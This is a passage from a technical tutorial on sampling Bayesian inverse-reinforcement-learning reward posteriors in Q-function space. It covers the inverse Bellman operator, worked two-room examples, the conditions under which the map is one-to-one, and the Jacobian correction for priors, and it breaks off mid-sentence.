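# Sampling Reward Posteriors in Value or Q-Function Space with the Inverse Bellman Operator

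## What a reward posterior is and why it is expensive to sample

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goals, expressed as a reward function, from a record of its behaviour. A reward function scores each action in each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes this function and an algorithm looks for behaviour with a high total score. People use the inverse method when a goal is easier to demonstrate than to write down. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how engineers used it to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres from an expert's flights, and how others used it to predict taxi routes.

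Usually many reward functions fit the same behaviour. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) introduced the Bayesian version of the problem, which gives each of these functions a probability. This distribution is called the reward posterior. An engineer can use it to find behaviour that does acceptably well under every plausible reward, or to decide which demonstration to ask for next.

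### The decision problem and its inverse

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. The transition probability $p(s'|s,a)$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and it does not depend on earlier states or actions. The reward $R(s,a)$ is a number for each state-action pair, though in some papers it depends on the state alone, or on the next state as well. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives after five steps is worth about 5.9 now. The return is the sum of the discounted rewards.

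A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and the state value is the largest Q-value in a state. The greedy policy takes the action with the largest Q-value everywhere, and it is optimal. Q-values obey the Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

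The unknown $Q$ appears on both sides of the equation, so we cannot read it off directly from the rewards. Solving for it is the planning problem. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the right-hand side is a contraction, meaning that applying it to two different guesses brings them closer together. Exactly one Q-function therefore satisfies the equation, and applying the right-hand side repeatedly converges to it.

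In the inverse problem, the learner knows the states, the actions, the discount factor and usually the transition probabilities, but not $R$. Instead, it has demonstrations, which are recorded state-action pairs from an agent called the expert. Many different rewards can explain the same demonstrations. A reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, since it makes every action equally good. Ramachandran and Amir give a less degenerate example with four states, in which the expert keeps returning to a state $s_1$ whose best action leads back to $s_1$ or to $s_2$ or $s_3$, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The expert may like $s_1$ itself, or may go there for the chance of reaching $s_2$ or $s_3$.

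More demonstrations do not remove the ambiguity. For any function $\Phi(s)$ of the state, adding the discounted expected $\Phi$ of the next state minus $\Phi(s)$ to every reward $R(s,a)$ lowers all the Q-values in state $s$ by $\Phi(s)$. This change, known as potential shaping, preserves the comparison between actions and therefore the behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that, for the noisy kind of expert that Bayesian methods assume, complete knowledge of the policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and shifts of reward between possible next states that leave the expected reward unchanged. Those shifts disappear if the reward depends only on state and action. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends a similar result to very general state and action spaces, for experts who also value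 randomness in their own choices. In that setting, the reward is also undetermined wherever the expert never goes.

According to Skalse and Abate, the remaining ambiguity is harmless if the learned reward is used only in its original environment, but the reward isn't guaranteed to produce good behaviour in a new one.

### Bayes' rule for rewards

Write $\mathcal{D}$ for the demonstrations and $Q_R$ for the Q-function that belongs to reward $R$. Bayes' rule then reads

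$$p(R|\mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D}|R)\; p(R)}{p(\mathcal{D})}, \qquad p(\mathcal{D}|R) \propto \prod_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}} \frac{\exp(\beta Q_R(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta Q_R(s,a'))}$$

The reward prior $p(R)$ describes what the learner believes about the rewards before seeing any behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior if the learner has no opinion, a Gaussian or Laplace prior if most states probably have rewards near zero, and a beta distribution with peaks at both ends if a few goal states have higher rewards than the rest. Priors can also relate the rewards of different states. In simulated adventure games, where neighbouring states tend to have related rewards, a prior that included this relationship did significantly better than the uninformed ones.

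The product on the right is the Boltzmann likelihood. It assumes that the expert picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of $\beta$ times its Q-value, independently at each step. The rationality constant $\beta$ sets how reliably the expert picks the better action. If two actions have Q-values 1 and 0.5, the expert takes the better one 73% of the time at $\beta = 2$, more than 99% at $\beta = 10$, and about half the time when $\beta$ is near zero. The likelihood depends only on the product of $\beta$ and the Q-values, so doubling all rewards and halving $\beta$ leaves it unchanged. A value of $\beta$ is therefore meaningful only alongside a prior that fixes the scale of the rewards. Experimenters usually set $\beta$ by hand. For example, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use 3 unless they state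 otherwise.

The full likelihood also includes the transition probabilities, but these are the same for every reward and cancel. Ramachandran and Amir fold the denominators in the product into a single constant and drop it, which is an error in the formula because the denominators depend on the reward. Without them, adding the same amount to every reward would raise the likelihood, even though it raises all Q-values equally and leaves the expert's choices unchanged. Later papers write the likelihood as above.

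The last factor, $p(\mathcal{D})$, is the likelihood averaged over all rewards, weighted by the prior. It makes the posterior integrate to one. Nobody can compute it exactly outside a few special cases, which is why people sample from the posterior instead.

A reward posterior is only as good as its model of the expert. Skalse and Abate show that even a mild error in the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities can produce a very large error in the inferred reward, and a posterior conditioned on the wrong model does not show that the model is wrong.

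### Drawing samples

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is a family of algorithms that draw samples from a distribution when its density is known only up to a constant. The basic version, Metropolis–Hastings, starts from the current point $x$ and proposes a new point $x^*$ at random. It then computes the ratio of the target density at $x^*$ to the density at $x$, with a correction if the proposal favours one direction over the other. The unknown constant cancels in this ratio. The chain moves to $x^*$ with probability equal to the ratio, or with certainty if the ratio is above one; otherwise it stays and counts $x$ again. In the long run, it visits each region in proportion to its probability. However, as Mukherjee and Vats (2026) explain in *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for (Physics) Dummies*, random proposals use no information about where the likely regions are, which is most harmful in high dimensions.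 Large jumps are mostly rejected, and small ones produce a string of nearly identical samples.

The effective sample size is therefore a better measure of progress than the number of samples. *A Survey of Monte Carlo Methods for Parameter Estimation* (2021) defines it as $T / (1 + 2\sum_\tau \rho(\tau))$, where $T$ is the length of the chain and $\rho(\tau)$ is the correlation between samples $\tau$ steps apart. If the correlation is 0.9 between neighbouring samples and shrinks by a factor of 0.9 with each further step, the sum is 9, and 1,000 samples carry about as much information as 53 independent ones. The fair way to compare two samplers is by the computing time each needs per effective sample.

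Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) uses the slope of the density to make better proposals. Mukherjee and Vats picture a ball in a frictionless bowl whose height at each point is minus the logarithm of the density, so likely points lie near the bottom. The algorithm gives the ball a random push, follows it for a while and proposes the place where it ends up, which can be far from the start and still likely. A computer has to approximate the ball's path in small "leapfrog" steps, each of which requires a gradient of the log density. If the path were exact, every proposal would pass the acceptance test, but the errors from finite steps lower the acceptance rate. On a one-dimensional bell curve with a path of length 10, the rate was 99.95% with steps of 0.1, about 92% with steps of 1, and 0.4% with one step of 10. A popular variant, the No-U-Turn sampler, sets the path length automatically so that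 the ball does not double back.

HMC needs a density with a usable gradient. It also has trouble crossing between separate peaks, and Ramachandran and Amir describe reward posteriors as typically having several.

### PolicyWalk

PolicyWalk, the sampler in the 2007 paper, is a Metropolis–Hastings chain over reward vectors. Each vector has one entry per state, and the entries lie on a grid with spacing $\delta$. The chain runs as follows.

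1. Pick a random reward vector on the grid and solve the planning problem for it by policy iteration, a standard method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Keep the resulting optimal policy in memory.
2. Propose one of the neighbouring grid points as the new reward.
3. Compute the Q-values of the stored policy under the proposed reward. For a fixed policy these are a linear function of the rewards, so this takes only linear algebra.
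4. Check whether any action in any state now beats the one that the stored policy takes. If none does, the policy is still optimal and its Q-values are the right ones. If some action does, repair the policy by running policy iteration again from the old policy, which usually takes just a few rounds.
5. Evaluate the likelihood from the Q-values and the prior from the rewards, and multiply them.
6. Accept or reject the proposal by the ratio of this product to the one at the current point. Return to step 2.

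The average of the accepted rewards (counting repeats) estimates the posterior mean, which is enough for some purposes. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the optimal policy for the mean reward also has the smallest expected loss over the posterior. In their experiments on random decision processes with 10 to 1,000 states, the method recovered rewards and policies substantially better than Ng and Russell's earlier non-Bayesian algorithm did.

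Ramachandran and Amir also prove that the chain converges quickly, in a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of states $N$. The theorem covers a uniform prior whose largest reward shrinks like $1/N$. Scaling the rewards back up afterwards changes the likelihood, although Ramachandran and Amir argue that the prior is no real restriction because the optimal policy stays the same. With $\beta$ fixed, shrinking the rewards by a factor of $N$ means assuming an expert whose choices are close to random, and raising $\beta$ to compensate makes the bound in the proof exponential in $N$. The theorem therefore gives little guarantee of fast convergence for an expert who is reliably good at the task in a large environment.

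### Where the time goes

The prior is defined over rewards, while the likelihood is a function of Q-values. A sampler that moves through reward space can evaluate the prior directly, but it has to plan to get the Q-values before it can evaluate the likelihood. According to Bajgar and colleagues, a single run requires solving thousands of planning problems. Arora and Doshi find that solving the decision process takes up most of the time in each iteration across inverse reinforcement learning in general. That time is polynomial in the number of states, but the number of states is exponential in the number of variables that describe them, so ten variables with ten values each give ten billion states.

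PolicyWalk's repair step reduces the computation but doesn't eliminate it. If $\delta$ is small, the stored policy usually remains optimal after a proposal, so repairs are rare, but the chain moves slowly and its samples are strongly correlated. To allow for this correlation, Bajgar and colleagues drew a million samples with PolicyWalk on a nine-state grid, compared with 1,000 with HMC. They also built a version of HMC that runs directly on rewards, for comparison. Each leapfrog step in that version changes the rewards and requires new Q-values, so 1,000 samples with ten leapfrog steps each would require 10,000 rounds of planning.

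Active learning further multiplies the computation. In the experiments of *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), every new demonstration triggered a new MCMC run from scratch, with 100 warm-up steps and then 200 to 1,000 more, depending on the environment. The experiments still used PolicyWalk, published eighteen years earlier, as the sampler for one of the environments.

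Several groups have tried to reduce the amount of planning. Arora and Doshi describe an approach that skips planning for a new decision process if it is similar enough to one already solved. Michini and How (2012) concentrated the computation on states near the demonstrations. Mandyam and colleagues (2023) solved the planning problem for a batch of rewards and fitted a smooth density to the results, though Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, judge that this method can still handle only very small problems. All three methods still calculate Q-values from rewards.

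Computing rewards from Q-values takes far less work than computing Q-values from rewards. Value iteration, a simple planning method, applies the Bellman equation repeatedly, and each sweep through the states is guaranteed to shrink the error only by a factor of $\gamma$. Guaranteeing a thousandfold reduction takes 66 sweeps at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 688 at $\gamma = 0.99$. If the Q-values are already known, the reward is the only unknown in the Bellman equation. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from each Q-value gives the reward in one pass, with about as much computation as a single sweep.

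## The inverse Bellman operator: from Q-values to rewards

To turn Q-values into rewards, the inverse Bellman operator $\mathcal{T}$ subtracts the discounted expected value of the next state from each of them:

$$(\mathcal{T}Q)(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, V(s')$$

Here $V(s')$ is the value of the next state. This value depends on how the agent acts from then on, so different assumptions about that behaviour give different operators.

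### Three versions of the operator

Three assumptions are common:

- The agent follows a fixed policy $\pi$, so $V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,Q(s,a)$. In this version, $Q(s,a)$ means the expected return from taking action $a$ and following $\pi$ afterwards.
- The agent acts optimally, so $V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a)$.
- The agent acts optimally but also values randomness in its own choices, so $V(s)$ is the soft value, $\log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$.

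The entropy of the policy, $-\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log \pi(a|s)$, measures its randomness. It is zero if the agent is certain to take one action, and $\log n$ if it chooses evenly among $n$ actions. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that an agent that maximises return plus entropy picks each action with probability proportional to $\exp Q(s,a)$, and that the value of a state to this agent is the soft value.

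The Boltzmann likelihood in Ramachandran and Amir's method has the same form, but it uses optimal Q-values, so it pairs with the Bellman operator that takes a maximum. The method models an expert who chooses noisily at every step, but calculates Q-values as if every choice from the next step on were optimal. Soft Q-values account for the later noise. They can also be interpreted through economists' models of dynamic discrete choice, where each action carries a private random bonus at each step and the agent always takes the best action given those bonuses. Kang shows that if the bonuses follow a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and unit scale, this agent has the same Q-function and choice probabilities as the one who values entropy, so no record of states and actions can distinguish the two.

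The soft value is at least the largest Q-value and exceeds it by at most $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of actions. For a rationality constant $\beta$ other than 1, the soft value is $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_a \exp(\beta Q(s,a))$, which exceeds the largest Q-value by at most $(\log n)/\beta$. The soft operator therefore approaches the optimal one as $\beta$ increases and the expert becomes more reliable.

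### A worked example with two rooms

Suppose an agent can be in room A or room B. In either room it can stay or move to the other room, and both actions always succeed. The discount factor is 0.9. The Q-values are 10 for staying in A, 9 for moving from A to B, 8 for staying in B and 9 for moving from B to A. The largest Q-value is 10 in A and 9 in B, so the optimal version of the operator gives

$$\begin{aligned}
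R(A,\text{stay}) &= 10 - 0.9 \times 10 = 1\\
R(A,\text{move}) &= 9 - 0.9 \times 9 = 0.9\\
R(B,\text{stay}) &= 8 - 0.9 \times 9 = -0.1\\
R(B,\text{move}) &= 9 - 0.9 \times 10 = 0
\end{aligned}$$

We can check these rewards by planning forward, using the plan of going to A and staying there. Staying in A forever earns 1 per step, which is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. Moving from B to A earns nothing now and leads to a room worth 10, so it is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. Moving from A to B before returning to the plan is worth $0.9 + 0.9 \times 9 = 9$, which is less than the 10 from staying. Waiting one more step in B is worth $-0.1 + 0.9 \times 9 = 8$, which is less than the 9 from moving. The plan is therefore optimal, and the four original Q-values are correct.

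A program that isn't given the plan would need 66 sweeps of value iteration, starting from zero, to bring every Q-value within 0.01, while the inverse operator takes four subtractions.

In the soft version, room A is worth $\log(e^{10}+e^{9}) = 10.313$ and room B is worth 9.313. The rewards become 0.718, 0.618, −0.382 and −0.282. Planning forward again confirms these rewards. The soft-optimal policy takes the better action 73.1% of the time, and its entropy is 0.582 in both rooms. Including this entropy, the average reward per step is 1.273 in A and 0.273 in B. From either room, the agent goes to A next with probability 0.731, so B is worth exactly 1 less than A. The value of A then satisfies $V(A) = 1.273 + 0.9\,(V(A) - 0.269)$, which gives 10.313.

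The same Q-values could also belong to an agent who tosses a fair coin in each room. The rooms are then worth 9.5 and 8.5, and the rewards change again:

| Room and action | Q-value | Reward if the agent tosses a coin | Reward if it acts optimally | Reward in the soft version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 10 | 1.45 | 1 | 0.718 |
| A, move | 9 | 1.35 | 0.9 | 0.618 |
| B, stay | 8 | 0.35 | −0.1 | −0.382 |
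| B, move | 9 | 0.45 | 0 | −0.282 |

The soft rewards are all lower than the optimal ones by the same amount, 0.282, because the Q-values of the two actions differ by 1 in both rooms. If that gap varied between rooms, the correction would too.

### Why the map is one-to-one

For any Q-function, the formula gives exactly one reward function. If the discount factor is below 1 and there are finitely many states and actions, every reward function also comes from exactly one Q-function.

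Suppose that two Q-functions, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, give the same reward under the optimal version. Subtracting one formula from the other leaves

$$Q_1(s,a) - Q_2(s,a) = \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,\big(\max_{a'} Q_1(s',a') - \max_{a'} Q_2(s',a')\big)$$

Let $D$ be the largest absolute difference between $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ over all states and actions. If no entry of a list changes by more than $D$, its maximum can't change by more than $D$. The right-hand side is therefore at most $\gamma D$ in absolute value everywhere, so $D \le \gamma D$. Since $\gamma < 1$, this is possible only if $D = 0$, which means the two Q-functions are the same.

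We still need to show that every reward $R$ has a Q-function. By the same inequality, each sweep of value iteration changes the Q-values by at most $\gamma$ times as much as the previous sweep, so the Q-values converge. Their limit satisfies the Bellman equation for $R$, so the inverse operator maps it back to $R$.

This proof uses only one property of the maximum, that it never changes by more than the largest change in its inputs. Kang proves that the soft value has the same property. If no entry of a list $f$ exceeds the matching entry of $g$ by more than $D$, then $\sum_a e^{f(a)} \le e^{D}\sum_a e^{g(a)}$. Taking logarithms shows that the soft value of $f$ exceeds that of $g$ by at most $D$, and the same argument works with the lists swapped. The rest of the proof is unchanged.

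For a fixed policy, the operator is linear, and its inverse is the sum of discounted expected rewards. In *IQ-Learn*, Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) prove that this version is one-to-one even when the value of the next state includes an entropy bonus. They also show that the operator with this bonus gives the same rewards as the soft one if the fixed policy picks actions in proportion to $\exp Q(s,a)$. In room A, for example, the average Q-value under that policy is 9.731, and adding the entropy of 0.582 gives the soft value of 10.313.

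The same inequality limits how much errors can grow. If two Q-functions differ by at most $D$, their rewards differ by at most $(1+\gamma)D$. In the other direction, a difference of $D$ between two reward functions can grow to $D/(1-\gamma)$ in the Q-values, which is $10D$ at $\gamma = 0.9$ and $100D$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. Relative errors can grow much more when computing rewards from Q-values, because the rewards are small differences between large numbers. If the Q-value for staying in A is too high by 0.1 and the one for moving from B is too low by 0.1, each is off by about 1%, but the reward for moving from B becomes −0.19 instead of 0, a large error compared with the top reward of 1.

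### Matching the number of unknowns

A one-to-one map of this kind needs the same number of unknowns on both sides. With $N$ states and $n$ actions, a reward $R(s,a)$ has $Nn$ entries, and so does a Q-function. If the reward depends only on the state, it has just $N$ entries, and its counterpart is the list of state values:

$$R(s) = V(s) - \gamma \max_a \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, V(s')$$

The proof above applies to this formula too. In the two rooms, state values of 10 and 9 give rewards of 1 for being in A and 0 for being in B. These rewards give Q-values of 10, 9.1, 8.1 and 9, in the order of the table. The original Q-values of 10, 9, 8 and 9 have the same maximum in each room, but no state-only reward can produce them, because they require different rewards for staying and moving. The Q-functions that state-only rewards can produce form a two-dimensional surface in the four-dimensional space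 of Q-functions, so a sampler that changes the four Q-values freely would almost never land on it.

Garg and colleagues suggest using state values for state-only rewards, but note that the Q-values then remain unknown. This is a problem mainly when the transition probabilities are also unknown, because with known transitions, one more sweep through the states gives the Q-values and therefore the likelihood.

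Rewards built from features cause the same mismatch. Engineers often write the reward as a weighted sum of a few features, such as speed and distance to the next car, and infer only the weights. *Around Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Score-based Classification* points out that, for a fixed policy, the Q-function is then a weighted sum with the same weights, but with each feature replaced by its expected discounted total under the policy. With three features, the possible Q-functions form a three-dimensional subspace, even if there are hundreds of states and actions.

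Under optimal behaviour, the surface bends wherever the best policy changes. Suppose the only feature is being in room A, with weight $w$. For positive $w$, the agent heads for A and the Q-values are $10w$, $9.1w$, $8.1w$ and $9w$. For negative $w$, it heads for B and they are $1.9w$, $w$, 0 and $0.9w$. So all possible Q-functions lie on two half-lines that meet at zero. A method that works with Q-values must stay on this surface, allow Q-functions that only roughly fit the features, or drop the features and use a separate reward for every state and action.

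A reward that also depends on the next state has more entries than the Q-function, so the Q-function determines only its average over next states. Similarly, if the reward has a random component, the Q-function determines only its expected value, which is why Bajgar and colleagues, in their variational method, describe the one-to-one relationship as one between optimal Q-values and the expected reward.

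### What breaks the map

At a discount factor of 1, the proof fails because the inequality becomes $D \le D$, which is always true. Adding any constant to every Q-value adds the same constant to the value of every next state, so the reward doesn't change and infinitely many Q-functions share it. Some rewards have no finite Q-function, such as a reward of 1 for every step in A, which gives an infinite undiscounted return. If every episode is certain to end whatever the agent does, the value of zero at the end fixes the level of the Q-values, and the map is one-to-one again.

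At any discount, the reward for the last step of an episode equals its Q-value, because nothing follows it. A program that still looks up Q-values for the terminal state will subtract numbers that no data constrains. Programmers often represent the end of an episode as a state that leads back to itself with zero reward. This works with the maximum, which gives the state a value of zero, but in the soft version the agent keeps collecting an entropy bonus there forever. With two actions and a discount of 0.9, the state has a value of $\log 2/(1-0.9) = 6.93$, so the computed reward for the step before it is 6.24 too low. Giving the terminal state only one action removes the bonus.

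Applying the operator also requires the transition probabilities. Suppose that moving from B succeeds only 80% of the time, and the agent otherwise remains in B. With the same Q-values, the reward for moving from B is now $9 - 0.9\,(0.8\times 10 + 0.2 \times 9) = 0.18$. A learner that assumes moves always succeed will compute 0 instead. It can't detect the mistake from the result, because every Q-function gives some reward under every transition model.

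If the transition probabilities are unknown, a learner can use the next states it observes. Garg and colleagues compute a reward for each observed transition as $Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$. With the optimal state values, this gives 0 when the move from B succeeds and 0.9 when it fails, and the expected value is the correct 0.18. The number is higher for a failed move because it makes up for the lower value of the room where the agent ends up, not because the agent prefers to fail. Squaring these single-sample estimates, however, introduces a bias.

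The last way to break the map is to choose the wrong kind of average for the next state. Since the expert picks actions with Boltzmann probabilities, it seems natural to weight the Q-values by these probabilities:

$$V(s) = \frac{\sum_a Q(s,a)\,e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_a e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}$$

For $\beta = 1$, this average is the soft value without the entropy bonus. Each Q-function still gives one reward, but several Q-functions can now give the same reward. The fixed-policy proof doesn't apply because the weights change with the Q-values. The average can change by more than the Q-values do, so the contraction argument fails at high discount factors. For example, with $\beta = 1$ and Q-values of 0 and 2.4, raising the larger one by 0.1 raises the average by 0.11.

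In *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi and Littman (2016) gave what they believe is the first published example of one reward with two such Q-functions. Their decision problem has two states and a discount factor of 0.98. A standard learning algorithm with $\beta = 16.55$ never converged, because random updates kept moving its estimates from one solution to the other.

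An even smaller example has a single room. Staying gives a reward of 0.2836 and leads back to the room, while leaving gives no reward and ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.98 and $\beta = 1$, Q-values for staying of 1.00, 1.85 and 14.18 all satisfy the equation. At 1.00, the agent expects to leave soon by chance, so staying has a low value and the agent leaves with probability 27% at each step. At 14.18, it hardly ever leaves, so it can expect a long stream of rewards. Each expectation leads to behaviour that makes it correct, and the reward alone doesn't determine which one the expert has. With the maximum or the soft value, 14.18 is the only solution.

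As a replacement, Asadi and Littman propose "mellowmax", which takes the logarithm of the mean of the exponentials instead of their sum. They prove that its output never changes by more than its inputs do, so the resulting Q-function is unique. If every state has the same number of actions, mellowmax differs from the soft value only by a constant. Using it in the inverse operator would therefore add the same amount to every reward.

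### From classifier scores to a named operator

The operator grew out of attempts to imitate experts by classification. Such a classifier scores every action in every state, and training raises the score of the expert's action above the others. The imitator then takes the action with the highest score, as a greedy policy does with Q-values. Klein, Geist and colleagues used this similarity in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification*. They built the score from the expert's expected feature totals, so the classifier's trained weights also defined a feature-based reward.

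In *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning*, Klein, Piot and colleagues (2013) removed the restriction on the score. They trained an ordinary classifier, treated its scores as Q-values, and applied the Bellman equation in reverse to obtain rewards. They then fitted a reward function to these rewards by regression. The method never solves a planning problem, and they proved that the expert's policy is close to optimal for the learned reward function.

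*Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning* (Piot, Geist and Pietquin, 2014) applies the reverse equation during training. The method assumes that the true reward is zero almost everywhere, and penalizes the size of the reward that the current scores imply. The penalty introduces information about the environment that a plain classifier does not use.

Such a penalty (or a prior) matters because classification doesn't determine the overall level of the scores in each state, and that level affects the rewards. In the two rooms, lowering both scores in B by 5 is a case of potential shaping, so it doesn't affect the classification, but it changes the rewards from 1, 0.9, −0.1 and 0 to 1, 5.4, −0.6 and −5.

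The name appeared in *Bridging the Gap Between Imitation Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where Piot, Geist and Pietquin defined an "inverse optimal Bellman operator". The operator maps solutions of the imitation problem one-to-one to solutions of the reward inference problem, and they used it to show that the two problems are equivalent.

*Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (Kalweit, Werling and colleagues, 2020) starts from the expert's action probabilities instead of classifier scores. If a Boltzmann expert with $\beta = 1$ stays in A 73.1% of the time, its two Q-values in A must differ by $\log(0.731/0.269) = 1$. Together with the values of the next states, these differences give a small system of linear equations for the rewards in each state. The method begins at the terminal states, where no next value is needed, and works backwards. If the environment has loops,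 as the two rooms do, it repeats the calculation until the values converge. A variant for unknown transitions learns the discounted value of the next state separately, from observed moves.

On a standard test problem, the method was up to several orders of magnitude faster than maximum-entropy methods, which plan repeatedly. Adding the same amount to all the rewards in a state leaves that state's equations satisfied, so the system always has infinitely many solutions, and the method returns one of them. Kalweit and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that the method can recover the expert's true reward.

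Garg and colleagues introduced the name "inverse soft Bellman operator" for the version with entropy, and credited Piot's group and Dvijotham and Todorov (2010) with similar operators. Their own algorithm trains a single Q-function and derives both the policy and the reward from it. Van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025) continued the classification approach in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions*. Their method can use any standard classifier to estimate the action probabilities, and it recovers a soft value function and a reward by repeated regression.

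## The change of variables and its determinant

A sampler that works in Q-function space needs a prior density for each Q-function, but people usually state the prior over rewards. The prior density of a Q-function equals the prior density of the reward that the inverse Bellman operator maps it to, multiplied by a factor that depends on the optimal policy.

### Why a density needs a correction factor

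A density is probability per unit of length, or per unit of volume if there are several variables. If a change of variables stretches an interval, the same probability covers a greater length, so the density falls.

Suppose an agent is in a single room where staying earns an unknown reward $R$ and leads back to the room, while leaving earns nothing and ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, if $R$ is positive, the best plan is to stay forever, so the Q-value of staying is $10R$. If $R$ is negative, the best plan after staying once is to leave, so the Q-value of staying is $R$.

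Suppose the prior on $R$ is uniform between −1 and 1, with a density of 0.5. The optimal agent is equally likely to stay or to leave. The Q-values run from −1 to 10, and half of the probability is spread over the positive ones, an interval of length 10, so their density is 0.05. A sampler that gave every Q-value the density of its reward would use 0.5 throughout and, after normalisation, put 10/11 (91%) of the probability on agents that stay.

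The correction is to multiply by the slope of the map from Q-values back to rewards:

$$p_Q(Q) = p_R(R(Q))\,\left|\frac{dR}{dQ}\right|$$

The slope is 1 for negative Q-values and 0.1 for positive ones, which restores the densities of 0.5 and 0.05. With several variables, the Jacobian matrix of partial derivatives replaces the slope, and the factor is the absolute value of its determinant. According to *Changes of variables*, part of the manual for the statistics program Stan, this number gives the change in volume at a given point.

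Whether a program needs the factor depends on which variable it samples. Stan's *Reparameterization and Change of Variables* explains that a program needs no correction if it samples a parameter and then transforms it. PolicyWalk does this when it samples rewards and calculates Q-values from them. A program that samples Q-values but evaluates its prior on the rewards computed from them does need the correction. It can drop a factor that is the same everywhere, because MCMC needs the density only up to a constant. In the single room, however, the factor differs between agents that stay and agents that leave.

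### The prior over Q-values

For any number of states and actions, the version of the inverse operator with a maximum makes the rewards a linear function of the Q-values, as long as a small change in the Q-values doesn't change the best action in any state. The maximum then picks out one Q-value per state. Raising $Q(s,a)$ by a small amount raises $R(s,a)$ by the same amount. If $a$ is the greedy action in $s$, it also lowers the reward of every state-action pair that can lead to $s$, by that amount times $\gamma$ times the probability of moving to $s$.

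In matrix form, the Jacobian is $I - \gamma \bar P$. The entry of $\bar P$ for the pairs $(s,a)$ and $(s',a')$ is $p(s'|s,a)\,\pi(a'|s')$, the probability that an agent following the greedy policy $\pi$ will be in $s'$ and take $a'$ one step after taking $a$ in $s$. The prior over Q-functions is therefore

$$p_Q(Q) = p_R(\mathcal{T}Q)\,\det(I - \gamma \bar P)$$

Bajgar and colleagues use this formula in ValueWalk, their MCMC method that samples Q-values. Multiplying the formula by the likelihood gives the posterior over Q-functions, and applying $\mathcal{T}$ to samples from that posterior gives samples from the reward posterior.

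The formula needs no absolute value because the determinant is always positive. $\bar P$ is a matrix of probabilities whose rows sum to at most one, so none of its eigenvalues is larger than 1 in absolute value. $I - \gamma \bar P$ therefore has an inverse at every discount factor below 1, which means its determinant is never zero. Since the determinant equals 1 at $\gamma = 0$ and changes continuously with $\gamma$, it stays positive.

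### A smaller matrix with the same determinant

With $N$ states and $n$ actions, the Jacobian has $Nn$ rows and columns, but most of them don't affect the determinant. In the two rooms, the greedy policy stays in A and moves from B. With staying listed before moving and room A before room B, the Jacobian is

$$I - \gamma\bar P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 1 & 0 & -0.9\\ 0 & 0 & 1 & -0.9\\ -0.9 & 0 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

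The second and third columns belong to actions that the greedy policy doesn't take. Each contains a single 1 on the diagonal, because changing the Q-value of such an action affects only its own reward. Expanding the determinant along these columns removes them together with the matching rows:

$$\det\begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0\\ -0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix} = 0.1$$

The remaining matrix is $I - \gamma P$, where $P$ contains the probabilities of moving from state to state under the greedy policy. The same elimination works for any number of states and actions.

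A softmax policy gives every action some probability, so no column is empty and the elimination fails. The result still holds. Write $\bar P = TM$, where $T$ has $Nn$ rows and $N$ columns and contains the transition probabilities, and $M$ has $N$ rows and $Nn$ columns and contains the policy. The product in the other order, $MT$, is the state-to-state matrix $P$. Now consider the block matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} I & \gamma T\\ M & I\end{pmatrix}$$

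Eliminating the lower-left block shows that its determinant is $\det(I - \gamma MT)$, and eliminating the upper-right block shows that it is $\det(I - \gamma TM)$. The two are therefore equal, and

$$\det(I - \gamma\bar P) = \det(I - \gamma P)$$

The standard way to compute a determinant takes time proportional to the cube of the number of rows. With five actions, the smaller matrix has one-fifth as many rows, which reduces this work by a factor of 125.

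If the reward depends only on the state, the sampler works with state values and the Jacobian is $I - \gamma P$ from the start. *Dynamic Programming Through the Lens of Semismooth Newton-Type Methods (Extended Version)* (Gargiani, Zanelli and colleagues, 2022) shows that policy iteration, a standard planning method, is a form of Newton's method for solving the Bellman equation, with the same matrix as the slope. Each iteration solves a linear system with this matrix, whereas the change of variables needs only its determinant.

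### What the determinant measures

To see how the determinant depends on behaviour, we can differentiate its logarithm with respect to the discount factor. Statisticians use the same log-determinant in models of networks where people's outcomes depend on those of their neighbours. In that setting, *Subnetwork Estimation for Spatial Autoregressive Models in Large-scale Networks* (2023) gives the derivative, which in the present notation is

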